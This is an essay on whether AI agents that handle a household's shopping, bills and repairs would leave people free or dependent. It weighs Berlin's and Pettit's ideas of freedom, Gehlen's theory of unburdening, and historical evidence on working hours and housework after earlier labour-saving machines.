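# Would advanced AI that runs material life leave people free or dependent?

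## What do "free", "dependent" and "imprisoned" mean here?

Much of the work of keeping people fed, housed and warm consists of ordering, paying, comparing, booking and filling in forms, and artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to take over these tasks. An AI agent is a program that receives a goal in ordinary language and carries out the steps itself, using websites, telephones and payment cards much as a human assistant would. Political philosophers and ethicists of technology disagree about whether people would be freer if advanced AI ran the whole of their material life. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, accepts that AI may give people more free time by automating menial labour, but argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media already subject them to a power they cannot hold to account. Green is more pessimistic in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, predicting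 that people who hand over every practical task will become "enslaved masters" who give orders to a servant they cannot do without.

In an imagined household of two parents and two children, an AI agent runs the food orders, heating, bills, repairs and travel. Groceries arrive before the milk runs out. When the heat pump rattles, the agent calls three engineers, picks a time when somebody is home and pays the invoice. One company, the provider, owns and runs the agent, which holds the family's passwords, payment cards and calendar. The family has been happy with the arrangement for four years, during which the provider has never refused them anything and nobody in the house has opened an electricity bill.

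Google already offers much of the desk work in this example. On 17 November 2026, Google's Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that the Tasks mode of its assistant, Gemini, was now free of charge in six countries. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini rang two car dealerships at once for Woodward, waited on hold and booked a service in under five minutes. It also traced a surprise electricity bill of $389 to a heat pump that switched on at peak prices.

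Scrubbing, carrying and mending still need people or robots, and the robots are only now arriving. The humanoid NEO, from the Norwegian-American firm 1X, was due in American homes at the end of 2026 for $20,000 or $499 a month, with human operators steering it at first (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). A San Francisco company is betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service (Frandino, 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*). In August, the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* still thought wider adoption would take years. By late November, The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) expected humanoids sooner than most people think, perhaps in the home before anywhere else. For now, people still do the household's plumbing and empty the dishwasher, and the family has handed over only the arranging.

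Three terms describe what happens in that house. Material complexity means the many linked tasks, including paperwork, by which people get food, shelter, energy, transport and repairs. Much of the difficulty comes from the links, since a late repair to the heat pump raises the electricity bill, which leaves less money for food. Unburdening (in German, *Entlastung*) means relieving people of a task so that they no longer spend effort or attention on it. Delegation is the share of tasks that a person or society hands to the AI.

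People can delegate more without being unburdened much. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, notes that Gemini needs a person's approval before it gives out payment or private account details, so a family that used it for everything would still have to read and answer its requests. An agent that never asked for approval would unburden them further, but it would also give them fewer chances to say no.

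### Three ideas of freedom

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) describes "negative" freedom, or freedom as non-interference, which people have to the degree that no other human being interferes with what they do. Berlin also compared this freedom to a set of doors, and said it depends on which doors are open, how many, how wide, and what lies beyond them (quoted in Philip Pettit's *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, 2009). Doors count even if nobody wants to use them, so the household's contentment doesn't show whether it is free in this sense. If the provider had barred the family from shopping anywhere else, they would be less free, even if they had never wanted to.

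Berlin distinguished inability from unfreedom. Someone who cannot jump ten feet into the air is not a slave, and likewise a father who can no longer make sense of an electricity tariff has lost an ability but no freedom. But Berlin added that poverty looks like a lack of freedom, and not merely of money, to anyone who believes that other people's arrangements keep them poor, whether or not those people intended it. By the same reasoning, the family can complain of unfreedom if they cannot leave their AI provider because it stores their records in a form no rival can read, but they have only a difficulty, on this view, if they cannot leave because running a house is hard. Real cases will often mix the two, and people will disagree about the proportions.

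Self-direction is Berlin's "positive" freedom, the wish to be one's own master, "deciding, not being decided for", with aims of one's own and the power to realise them. Garnett, in *Unity and Disunity in the Positive Tradition*, warns that philosophers have used the label for several different goods, among them collective self-rule, personal self-government and human flourishing. The narrow meaning, living by aims one has formed and can pursue oneself, is the useful one for the household. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides a very similar idea into two parts: having values that are one's own and not the product of manipulation, and having the ability and opportunity to act on them. Both depend on competence, which the report defines as understanding, planning and self-control.

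Green would say the household is not self-directed. The parents choose the ends (dinner by seven, the house at twenty degrees) and the agent chooses every means, so without it they would have no way of meeting their wants. Yet Green also accepts that gaining a new capacity is probably worth the dependency in most individual cases, and does not object to relying on fire or electricity. Green objects to handing over everything, and above all to handing over thinking. That seems right as far as it goes, but self-direction depends on more than how much people delegate. A mother who spends her recovered evenings rehearsing with a choir has formed an aim and pursues it by her own effort. Having software buy the dinner takes little away from this, unless cooking was the thing she loved, in which case it takes away a lot.

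Berlin distrusted the positive idea because rulers had abused it. Once a ruler claims to know what people's "real" selves want, he can coerce them and call the result their freedom. The agent would do something similar on a small scale if it cancelled the family's Friday takeaway because, if they were wiser, they would want less salt. That may be good for them, but in Berlin's view it still interferes with what they chose, and appealing to their wiser selves doesn't make it their own decision.

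The philosopher Philip Pettit, who with the historian Quentin Skinner did most to revive the third idea, thinks that Berlin's open doors are not enough for freedom. *The instability of freedom as noninterference* (2011) starts from Thomas Hobbes, for whom a choice is free if the option one prefers is open. On that rule, people could free themselves by ceasing to want whatever is closed to them. Berlin's rule that every door must be open blocks this, but people could still free themselves by staying on good terms with whoever can shut the doors. Pettit concludes that freedom requires that nobody have such power over the doors. He calls this freedom as non-domination. People are dominated if they are subject to a power that could interfere at will and that they cannot control, even if it never interferes.

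Pettit's domestic example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. According to Prospect's *Book review* of his *Just Freedom*, Nora's husband denies her nothing and doesn't interfere with her choices, but she is still in his power. The idea can apply to companies too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination says the Roman republican tradition already distinguished domination by the state (*imperium*) from domination by private parties (*dominium*). A company that runs people's kitchens would fall under *dominium*.

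Jonah Goldwater argues that the third idea isn't needed, because the cases in which someone is supposedly unfree without interference do contain interference, so the older idea can handle them. To call the household unfree, anyone who follows Goldwater has to find something the provider has actually done to the family, while anyone who follows Pettit need only show what the provider is in a position to do.

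Whether the family in the example is free depends on which of the three meanings we use. The provider has never blocked a choice, so they are free from interference. But they are dominated if the provider could raise the price, drop a supplier or close the account whenever it liked, without answering to a regulator or court. Their self-direction depends on what they do with their days. A couple who do all their own paperwork, with no provider over them, may suffer neither interference nor domination and still have too little time to pursue more than a few aims of their own. Interference can also occur without domination. If the family sets a spending limit, as Gemini's users can, an agent that refuses a purchase above it interferes with their choice, but under a rule they made and can lift. Hamilton cites Pettit's own example of this, the alcoholic who is grateful to the friend who locks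 the drinks cupboard.

### Using, forgetting, needing, being stuck

The phrase "dependent on AI" covers several conditions that call for different remedies. The mildest is using AI as a tool. For example, a family that lets an AI agent pay its bills could go back to paying them by hand next month, though this would take a tedious afternoon.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after some months of AI help, and presumably cooks can lose their skills too. Deskilling alone need not give the agent power over anyone. A father who has forgotten how to make a stew can buy one in any supermarket, or learn again in a few weeks.

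People become dependent on the AI when they need it for something they could not get without it, or could get only with great effort or expense. Deskilling is one way this happens. Green describes another, in which nobody loses a skill. The AI does a job that no human could ever do because there is too much data, and people then need the AI for that job. Green keeps the word "dependency" for this second case, though both are dependence in the wider sense. The $389 bill is not an example of the second case, since a patient person with a stack of old statements could have found the fault. But if the agent also shifted the running times of ten thousand heat pumps, minute by minute, so that the local grid never overloaded and everyone paid less, it would be doing a job that no office full of clerks could do.

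People can recover a skill they once had by practising or following a manual. When a machine does a task that people could never do themselves, their only protections are a second machine, a simpler way of living that does without the task, or some control over whoever runs the first machine.

Imprisonment here means dependence that people can't escape without unbearable hardship and can't change by objecting. Both conditions must hold. Hardly any city household can change its water supplier or dig a well, but it would be odd to call the water company's customers prisoners if voters and regulators can force it to mend its pipes or lower its charges. What counts as unbearable varies from person to person. A blind man whose AI agent reads him his post would lose far more by giving it up than his sighted neighbour would, so the same service on the same terms could imprison him but not her.

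Exit can also mean either changing provider or doing without the service altogether. Fox News' *8 seriously annoying tasks you can hand off to an AI agent* (2026) lists ChatGPT Work and Meta's Muse beside Google's agent, so a family might be able to leave any one company and still be unable to live without an agent. The businesses that agents deal with also affect how easy it is to switch. Steele reports that United Airlines has announced limits on AI agents and that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, so a household that moved to Muse could not use it to shop there.

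### Four tests

Four questions sort cases of unburdening, whether the case is a single family or a whole country.

1. Could people manage without the service? They need not manage as well. The question is whether they could eat, keep warm and pay what they owe for as long as an outage or a dispute might last, by their own skill or with the help of other people.

2. Could they change provider? This asks about practice and not about the contract. A right to leave is worth little if the family's records, passwords and standing orders stay behind, or if shops refuse the new agent.

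3. Can they contest how it is run? A complaints form that changes nothing does not pass. The family, or somebody acting for them, must be able to get a decision explained and reversed, and to influence the rules by which the agent makes the next one. People who fail this test as well as the two before it are imprisoned in the sense defined above, however kindly the provider treats them.

4. Do they use the freed time for aims of their own? A household could pass the other three and do badly here, if the hours saved on bills went straight into longer shifts at work or into whatever the same company's screen put in front of them. This is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. Watching television all evening may be exactly what a tired nurse wants. And Green's worry about recommendations and nudges is that a system which supplies the means may in time shape the wants too, in which case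 asking the family whether they are doing what they want would not settle the matter.

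## Why think that relief from material tasks makes people free?

People who expect AI to make its users freer usually rely on one of two arguments. The first is that time and attention are scarce, so a machine that takes over a task leaves people more of both for their own aims. The second, a reply to the fear of dependence, is that everyone already depends on others for food, heat and shelter, and hardly anybody thinks this alone makes them unfree. Both arguments are much older than computers, and the writers who first made them attached conditions that are easy to forget.

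### Time for something better

Aristotle's *Politics*, written around 350 BC, treats a household's slaves as living tools, much as a ship's pilot has a lifeless tool in the rudder and a living one in the look-out man. Aristotle argues that if every tool could do its own job, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", and the shuttle wove and the plectrum played the lyre with no hand to guide them, master craftsmen would need no servants and masters would need no slaves. A service that delivers groceries before a family runs out of milk is already something like a tool that anticipates its user's will.

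Aristotle's remark belongs to a defence of slavery, where it explains why households need slaves: tools don't move by themselves. He was neither predicting that they would nor asking for anyone to be freed. An argument that relief from material tasks makes people free also needs a later passage, where Aristotle writes that those whose position puts them above toil leave the household to a steward and "occupy themselves with philosophy or with politics". Together the two passages suggest that self-moving tools could give everybody the life that slavery gave to a few. Aristotle never drew this conclusion, since he believed that some people were slaves by nature and better off under a master. But a reader who rejects natural slavery and keeps the rest has a good argument, because a Greek gentleman's leisure was wrong in that it depended on slaves, and a self-moving shuttle would remove that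 objection.

It also matters that politics is on the list. Aristotle's citizens rule and are ruled in turn, so part of the time that a steward saved them went into governing the city.

Marx knew the passage about the shuttles and quoted it with some bitterness, because he thought factory owners had used the best means of shortening work to fill the worker's whole day. His own version of the hope is in *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels published from Marx's manuscripts in 1894. The "realm of freedom", Marx writes, begins only where people stop working out of necessity. People in every kind of society have to wrestle with nature to stay alive, and as they develop, the realm of necessity grows with their wants. They can have limited freedom within that realm if the "associated producers" control production together, instead of letting it rule them like a blind force, and do the work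 with the least effort and in conditions worthy of human beings. True freedom lies beyond that realm, in developing human powers for their own sake. It still needs the realm of necessity as its basis, and its "basic prerequisite" is a shorter working day.

Marx's arithmetic in the same passage shows how the working day could shrink. He divides the day into necessary labour, which produces what the workers themselves live on, and surplus labour, which produces everything else. Any society needs some surplus to insure against accidents and provide for a growing population. Suppose workers do nine hours of necessary labour and three of surplus labour, for a twelve-hour day. If better tools cut the necessary labour to three hours, workers can still do three hours of surplus labour in a six-hour day. The other six hours are then free, unless someone claims them for more surplus labour. Advanced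 AI would reduce the necessary hours further, perhaps close to zero.

By Marx's standard, an AI that fed and housed everyone would provide the prerequisite of freedom but not all of it. People would have their days to themselves and more room to direct their own lives. But if a single company ran the system and answered to nobody, people would still depend on production they didn't control, much as they had depended on the market or the weather.

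### Attention for something better

Neither Aristotle nor Marx explains why people can't pursue higher things alongside their chores. The German philosopher and sociologist Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976) tried to explain this, and he made unburdening (*Entlastung*) the centre of his theory of human nature.

The theory starts from Gehlen's claim in *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* ("The soul in the technological age", 1957) that humans have few specialised organs and unreliable instincts, so no particular environment suits them and they must use their intelligence to change whatever surroundings they find. *The Institution of Life in Gehlen and Merleau‑Ponty* (2018) describes an earlier version of this idea in the work of the philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder. But Gehlen was the first to build a whole account of human beings around it, according to *Man as a deficient being*, an entry from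 DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics.

Sánchez Carballido (2009) explains in *La crítica conservadora de la civilización técnica en Arnold Gehlen* that, on Gehlen's view, people lack firm instincts to filter stimuli, so they face more than they can attend to, both from the world and from their own inner life. They cope by pausing between impulse and act to wait, weigh things up and decide. Sánchez Carballido calls this pause the ultimate seat of human freedom. But a person who had to stop and decide about everything would be no better off than one distracted by every stimulus.

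Habit solves this problem. People try an action, correct it when it goes wrong and repeat it until it becomes automatic. Gehlen quotes the physiologist R. Wagner, who wrote that this frees the cerebral cortex again from everyday and trivial matters and makes it available for rarer demands. A father who can chop onions without thinking about the knife can listen to his daughter describe her day while he does it.

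Tools extend the process beyond the body. Gehlen sorts them by what they do for people. Weapons substitute for organs that humans lack, hammers and telephones strengthen the organs they have, and wheeled carts spare them from dragging loads. An aeroplane does all three. He takes a three-stage history of technology from the engineer Hermann Schmidt. A person using a hand tool supplies both the strength and the thought. A powered machine supplies the strength, and an automaton makes the mental effort unnecessary too, so people achieve their purpose without contributing anything physical or mental. Gehlen's example in 1957 was a hot-water tank's thermostat, which measures the result of its own heating and switches the current on or off accordingly. He thought a car that steered itself, relieving its driver, was technically conceivable.

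Institutions do for a society roughly what habits do for one person. Marriage, law and property settle in advance many questions that people would otherwise have to fight or bargain over every time. In Gehlen's book, institutions also preserve ideals. People who pursue their own advantage through the law have to concede something to justice to get what they want, so some justice is possible even among selfish people.

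Gehlen concludes that each kind of relief frees effort that people once spent on motivating, testing and checking their simplest actions, and makes it available for thought, art and moral life. This conclusion is more secure than his biological claim that humans are "deficient", which depends on what one compares them with (few animals have hands as good). The argument for relief only needs the premise that attention is limited, which people notice when they try to write a letter while looking after a toddler.

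Gehlen thought that people have to fit into institutions to gain relief, and that they give up some freedom by doing so. In a West German radio debate with the philosopher Theodor Adorno, published in English as *Is sociology a science of man?* (Adorno and Gehlen, 1965), he conceded that institutions limit freedom and that every one of them contains much unfreedom. He said that somebody who wants to improve a university has to serve in it for years first and "swallow quite a lot".

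Gehlen also thought that people could have too much relief. Sánchez Carballido distinguishes ordinary relief, in which people make subordinate movements automatic, from an "excessive" relief that spreads to decisions. Once people stop using the gap between impulse and act, they feel lost and distressed, even though they have less to do. Gehlen thought a life without any hardship was dangerous, and his remedy was an ascetic attitude together with strong institutions.

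Many readers are suspicious of Gehlen's remedy because of his politics, and with reason. He joined the Nazi party in 1933 and wrote a book in 1935 meant to create a "National Socialist philosophy", according to Sociopedia's *Gehlen, Arnold*. A law of April 1933 allowed the regime to purge Jewish, pacifist and left-wing lecturers, and Gehlen, then 29, began his rise by standing in for professors who had lost their posts, according to Klinger (1997), *Zucht und Leistung* ("Discipline and achievement"). By 1942 he was head of the German Philosophical Society. Hiroki Hashimoto, the Japanese translator of an earlier radio debate, Adorno and Gehlen's *公共性* (1964), thinks Gehlen can be read as keeping some distance from Nazi ideas after the first years, but considers his complicity beyond doubt.

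Critics see Gehlen's Nazi Party membership reflected in his theory. Klinger's subtitle describes his anthropology as that of the Nazi "leader state", and Jürgen Habermas, his chief opponent after the war, called his work an institutionalism hostile to the Enlightenment. Their reasoning is roughly that if people are frail without institutions, and institutions are hard to build and easy to wreck, then every attempt at emancipation looks reckless and obedience to the existing order looks prudent, whatever that order is. Gehlen explained his conservatism differently in the 1965 debate. He said that he and Adorno had lived through four forms of government, three revolutions and two world wars, and that he wanted to conserve what was left.

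Gehlen's Nazi record doesn't make his argument false, but it is a reason to scrutinize his inference that because people need some stable institutions, they should serve the ones they have. The case for unburdening doesn't need that inference.

Adorno agreed that people seek relief, but denied that their nature drives them to it. He argued that the distress they flee comes from the same institutions they flee to, a pattern psychoanalysts call identification with the aggressor. As long as people are unburdened and nobody expects them to take full responsibility for themselves, he said, "their welfare and happiness in this world will be an illusion". When Gehlen asked whether one should really impose that much reflection on everybody, Adorno said yes.

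Gehlen and Adorno disagreed less about institutions than it may seem. In the philosopher Christoph Menke's account, Gehlen thinks institutions make freedom possible by limiting it, while Adorno thinks they destroy it. According to a reply published by Normative Orders, a research centre in Frankfurt, the two men agreed on more than this contrast suggests. Adorno said in their debate that he, too, insisted on institutions in a certain way, but he wanted less oppressive ones, even if they relieved people less.

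For the household with the AI agent, Adorno's point applies to the paperwork but not to the cooking. Companies and public offices created the burdens of peak-hour tariffs, renewal dates and claim forms, and the family might gain more from a simpler tariff than from an agent that can handle a complicated one. But hunger and cold existed before any institution, and someone or something has to deal with them every day.

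In 2024 the education scholar Alexander Sidorkin wrote that he expected the loss of skills to AI to free people in the long run, and called this "liberatory alienation". The young Marx had described workers as alienated when their products and their own abilities became foreign to them. Sidorkin accepts that people suffer when a machine takes over a skill they were proud of, but compares the loss to shedding skin. Few people today feel less human because they can't make their own footwear, as Roman soldiers could, or navigate by the stars, as Polynesian sailors could. He suggests that AI will likewise take over the mechanics of writing and leave people with original and discerning thought, and more broadly with creativity, agency and the capacity for joy. He thinks people won't need to hand creativity over to machines even if machines could be creative, just as a choir has no reason to disband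 because better recordings exist.

Sidorkin blames Marx for making productive labour the essence of being human. The charge fits the early manuscripts better than the third volume of *Capital*, which places true freedom outside production. A more serious difficulty is that the image of shed skin gives no way of telling beforehand which abilities people can safely lose. It treats any lost ability as skin, whether that is making boots or writing a page of prose, although many writers find out what they think only by drafting. Sidorkin is more cautious about politics. He notes that badly paid workers in poorer countries label the data on which AI systems train, and may not share in the liberation, and he says people must first win the struggle over who controls the technology. Marx set the same condition, and unless it is met, the relief from work that Sidorkin describes does not amount to freedom.

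### Depending on others without being unfree

Even if relief from material tasks makes the family dependent, they have not necessarily lost anything, because they were never independent. Aristotle says that an isolated individual is not self-sufficient, and that anyone who has no need of society must be "either a beast or a god". Families join to form villages, and villages form a state, because only the larger community comes near to supplying its own needs. The state forms to meet the bare needs of life and continues so that people can live well. In his view, needing one another in this way does not make people less free.

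In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith treats dependence on others as compatible with freedom when it is spread across enough people. Even a day-labourer's coarse woollen coat is the joint work of shepherds, spinners, weavers, dyers, sailors and toolmakers, most of whom he will never meet, but Smith did not think this made him their servant. In an earlier age, a great landowner fed his retainers at his own table, and they had to obey him because they had no other living. A tradesman in a commercial town lives off hundreds of customers, so he is obliged to all of them to some extent but not absolutely dependent on any one.

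In Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), feminist philosophers criticise the idea that an autonomous person needs no one. People learn to form their own aims from parents, teachers and friends, and they keep that ability partly because others treat them as worth listening to. Some relational theorists hold only that relationships cause autonomy. Others hold that certain relationships are part of autonomy itself, so a woman whom everyone around her treats as a child lacks some of it, however clear her wishes are. On either view, the question is whether the people and systems a person depends on strengthen or weaken her ability to choose, rather than how much she depends on them. This helps defenders of AI only up to a point, because it also counts against a comfortable dependence that leaves someone less sure of her own judgement.

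Eva Feder Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999), which draws on her life with a daughter who has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that everyone is helpless in infancy, and many again in illness and old age, so a theory of justice that imagines only independent adults leaves out part of every life. The book gives as much attention to carers. Someone who spends her days looking after another person can't easily earn a living or press her own claims, and so becomes dependent herself, which is why Kittay thinks society owes carers support as well. The case for relief from material tasks is unusually strong for carers. If an AI agent handled a disabled son's insurance claims, prescriptions and transport, a mother who spends two hours a day on these tasks could give that time to him, or to sleep.

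Disabled people who campaigned for "independent living" redefined independence. Their movement opened its first centre in Berkeley, California, in 1972. Doctors and social workers had measured independence by how much a patient could do unaided, but the campaigners measured it by how much control a person had over his own life, including who helped him, when and how. By this measure, a man who takes two hours to dress himself and is then too tired to go out is less independent than one who dresses in fifteen minutes with an assistant and goes to work. The campaigners therefore cared a great deal about who employed the assistant. In Britain they won a law in 1996 that allowed councils to give disabled people money to hire their own helpers. Until then, councils had generally set the terms of that help.

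People can accept any amount of help from an AI without being degraded, as long as they stay in charge of that help. This is the best reply to anyone who thinks that relying on an AI is degrading in itself.

### Premises that AI might break

Aristotle's master did not need to know how to cook. He only had to give orders that his slaves knew how to carry out, which Aristotle considered no great science. Green, who calls people in that position "enslaved masters", thinks the same ignorance puts them in bondage. Aristotle could accept this ignorance because the slave belonged wholly to the master, while the master did not belong to the slave. The family's agent, however, belongs to the provider, which can change how it carries out the parents' orders. A Greek gentleman whose steward belonged to a rival would have had less peace of mind for philosophy, even if the steward ran the kitchen well.

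Marx's argument has a different weak point. He expected people to control production because they were the producers, and he assumed that some necessary labour would always remain. An AI that did all the work would abolish both the drudgery and the role through which people were supposed to gain control. Adorno described the fear this causes in the 1965 debate with Gehlen, saying people sense that "it all runs without us" and that they are potentially unemployed and "being drip-fed". The fear is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that people who don't work must lose control. Pensioners produce little that anyone sells, yet they still have a say in how the water company behaves because they vote. If nobody's labour were needed, though, political rights alone would have to give people the control they have so far had through both rights and work.

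Gehlen assumes that people have tested their routines before they stop thinking about them. The father once paid attention to the knife, but he never tried out, corrected or approved the routine by which the agent picks an electricity tariff. People also take over many of their routines from others, and Sánchez Carballido allows for this by counting inherited culture among the filters that a habit must pass. But customs change slowly and in view of everyone who follows them, whereas a provider can rewrite the agent's routines overnight. Gehlen also assumed that relief would free people's energy for higher tasks that only they could do. If machines can do those tasks as well, people will take up thought or music only because they want to. That may be a purer freedom than any Gehlen described, unless people turn out to need the effort, which is a separate dispute.

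Smith's reply to the fear of dependence works only while people depend on many others. When an AI agent does a family's ordering, there will still be many farmers, engineers and power stations, but the family will reach them all through one account. Closing that account would cut the family off from all of them at once, which no single grocer could do. The technology doesn't require a single account, and a family with two rival agents would be more like Smith's tradesman than the landowner's retainer.

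The independent living movement cares most about people's control over the help they receive, and AI could offer more of it than human helpers do. An agent doesn't get impatient when somebody changes his mind, and it will read a blind man his letters at three in the morning. But control also depends on who can train, instruct and dismiss the helper. A disabled man who employs his own assistant can do all three, while his neighbour, who takes whomever the agency sends, can only give instructions and hope that the agency approves. The family instruct their agent all day, but the provider trains it, updates it and decides when to withdraw it, so their position is closer to the neighbour's.

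## Did earlier labour-saving technology free people?

The argument that AI would free people assumes that when a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it has that time free. Machines have been taking over tasks in factories and kitchens for two centuries, so economists and historians can check this assumption. They have found that people kept some of the time saved, but Americans in the middle of life had hardly more leisure at the end of the twentieth century than at the start.

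### The fifteen-hour week

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. He relied on compound interest, since capital that grows by 2% a year multiplies seven and a half times in a century. Barring major wars and a large rise in population, people would then have met, or nearly met, their absolute needs, the ones they feel whatever their neighbours have. Keynes thought people were so used to striving that they would still need some work to be content, and he suggested three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week, to share out the little that was left. The fifteen hours were not an estimate of how much work would still be necessary.

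He was roughly right about output. American labour productivity rose eightfold during the twentieth century (Ramey 2010, *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*). He was wrong about hours, by an amount that depends on whose hours one counts.

Working hours fell a long way for people with jobs. WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) summarises a study of 57 countries and regions, in which the average working year shrank from about 3,200 hours in 1800 to 2,100 in 2025. Output per hour rose from about €0.70 to €16, and people took 35–40% of that gain as shorter hours. By a rough calculation, someone who still worked 3,200 hours would produce about €49,000 a year more than in 1800, and working 2,100 hours instead gives up about €18,000 of that. Annual hours fell by nearly 60% in Germany and around 40% in Britain between the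 late nineteenth century and the 2010s, according to Our World in Data. But Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* says the fall ended in the 1980s, and argues that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since.

Counting people without jobs as well as workers gives a different result. Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, combined labour surveys from 160 countries and found no sign that people aged 20 to 59 work less as their country grows richer. Americans of that age worked about 30 hours a week on average in 1900, and they still do. Men's hours fell, but women took paid jobs and made up the difference. Teenagers and old people do work much less in rich countries, but Gethin and Saez attribute this to schools and pensions. Once they accounted for those, national income no longer predicted how much the young and the old worked.

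Gethin and Saez leave out unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare. A woman who swapped forty hours of housework for forty hours in an office would add forty hours of work to their figures, even though she had no less free time than before.

Ramey and the economist Neville Francis measured free time more directly. They estimated how many hours Americans spent on paid work, housework, school, commuting and personal care, and counted the rest as leisure. People aged 25 to 54 had about as much leisure in 2005 as in 1900. Those aged 14 to 25 gained about five hours a week, and those over 65 gained fourteen. The working week in manufacturing fell from 60 hours to 40, but manufacturing employed only a fifth of workers in 1900. Among all men of prime working age, including those without jobs, average paid work fell from 50 hours a week to 37, while women of that age added 18 hours.

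Leisure in these figures is the time left after subtracting all the other categories, so any errors in those categories affect it. Most of the early time-use studies covered only a few hundred people, so the estimate for 1900 could easily be out by a few hours. Even so, an eightfold rise in productivity should show up more clearly in the figures if people had taken much of the gain as free time. Ramey suggests that they may have taken some of it as more pleasant work instead. A clerk in a heated office has no more leisure than a farmhand who worked the same hours outdoors in winter, but most clerks would prefer the office.

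### Washing machines and wages

Housework should be the best place to look for relief, because household machines replaced tasks that hardly anyone enjoyed. Around 1890, only 24% of American homes had running water and none had central heating (Econlib, 2003). The average household carried seven tons of coal and 9,000 gallons of water a year. In 1900, nearly all families washed their clothes on a scrubboard.

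Joann Vanek's *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974) compared American women's housework with that of fifty years earlier. Women with jobs spent less time on it than their mothers and grandmothers had, but women outside the labour force spent just as much. Ramey later pooled nearly every American time-use study since 1912 and adjusted the averages to represent the whole country. She also found that full-time housewives' hours fell only slightly between 1900 and 1965. Among all women of prime working age, housework fell by six hours a week over that period and by another twelve by 2005, with most of the later fall coming by 1975. Most household appliances had spread before 1965, so they do not easily explain why the larger fall came afterwards. The timing fits better with women taking jobs, though appliances may have made it possible for some of them to do so.

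The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan (1985) explains in *More Work for Mother* why housewives gained so little. Men, children and servants had done much of the work that machines replaced. Husbands had chopped wood and sons had carried water, so gas and piped water relieved them of those chores, while wives lost their helpers and kept the cooking and washing. Standards of cleanliness also rose. In *Less Work For Mother?*, an essay for Invention & Technology, Cowan writes that nobody had to beat rugs any more, or whisk egg whites for an hour to make an angel food cake. Yet housewives spent about as many hours on housework in 1980 as their grandmothers had in 1910. That was 50 to 60 hours a week, according to a University of Houston summary of her argument.

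So the machines did free people, including the boy who no longer carried water, but the time saved didn't necessarily go to the person who ran the machine. Higher standards are also harder to count as a loss than Cowan's title implies. Clean sheets every week have some value, and a family that chose them over a free afternoon was not wronged. The housewife had more reason to complain if her neighbours, her husband or advertisers set the standard and she did the washing.

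Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005), in *Engines of Liberation*, give the appliances more credit. In their mathematical model, each household decides whether to buy the new machines and whether the wife should take a job. As machines get cheaper, running a home takes less labour, and more wives use the saved time for paid work. The model shows that appliances could have had this effect, but it can't rule out other causes. Ideas for India describes the main rival explanation, that changing social norms and new kinds of jobs drew women out of the home and appliances had little to do with it. Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez (2025), in *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation*, found that labour force participation in Peru rose as the price of imported appliances fell, which fits Greenwood's account but doesn't settle the matter.

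Cowan disagrees with Greenwood and colleagues less than their titles suggest. Cowan describes women who stayed at home and whose hours of housework did not fall, while Greenwood and colleagues try to explain why so many women took paid jobs.

After apartheid, South Africa brought electricity to rural households on a large scale. Officials didn't choose places at random, so simply comparing villages with and without power would be misleading. *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (Dinkelman, 2011) addressed this partly by using the slope of the land. Power lines cost more on steep ground, so flat places were more likely to get electricity for reasons that Dinkelman assumed had nothing to do with jobs. Women's employment rose significantly within five years. Both men and women appeared to work longer hours, and Dinkelman thinks electricity raised employment partly by freeing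 women from work at home. Men's earnings rose, but women's wages fell, as one would expect if many women started looking for work in places with few employers.

In *Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment*, Bensch, Gotz and Ankel-Peters (2020) repeated the analysis, and their checks cast doubt on the slope assumption. If flat land is also easier to farm or build roads on, slope could affect jobs even without electricity. Electricity also does not seem to lengthen working hours everywhere. Rathi and Vermaak (2018) found that in rural India, people in paid work earned more each year after their homes got electricity, and both men and women worked fewer hours.

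Free time is a poor measure of what these women gained from a job. A wife who swaps housework for an office job may have no more leisure, but she earns a wage and no longer depends entirely on her husband's goodwill. On Pettit's view, this independence is a gain in freedom. The gain was presumably smaller for the South African women, whose wages fell while men's earnings rose.

### How saved hours get used up

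Standards rose for childcare as well as laundry. Parents' time with their children doubled after 1961, according to Gershuny's *Time for the family* (1997), and by 1995 mothers with full-time jobs spent more time on childcare than mothers without jobs had in 1961. If parents did this because they enjoy their children, it was a good use of the hours that machines saved. But Ramey and the economist Garey Ramey think part of the American increase came from parents tutoring their children and filling their after-school hours to get them into good universities. College-educated parents added the most time in the United States, while in Canada, where universities are not steeply ranked, their childcare time did not rise.

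Keynes had allowed for this kind of striving. He treated the needs that people satisfy only by getting ahead of others as a separate class, and conceded that they might be insatiable. The desire for a place at a sought-after university is one example. If every family gets two more free hours and spends them on tutoring, the number of places stays the same and the families are no better off.

Buying things instead of making them also created work. Trinity University's *The Division of Household Labor Between Spouses* describes how ready-made food and clothes shifted housework towards shopping, driving children about, dealing with service agencies and keeping the family budget. A woman who no longer sewed shirts had to compare prices, pay the bill and return any shirts that didn't fit. AI agents are now taking over this kind of organising, much of which earlier labour-saving goods brought into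 the home.

When technology saves labour, an employer can ask for more output instead of shortening the working day. How employers and workers divide the gain depends partly on law and bargaining. According to WID.world, trade unions and working-class parties played a critical part in the long fall in working hours. Gethin and Saez found that limits on working time, overtime rules and paid leave affect a country's working hours much more than taxes do.

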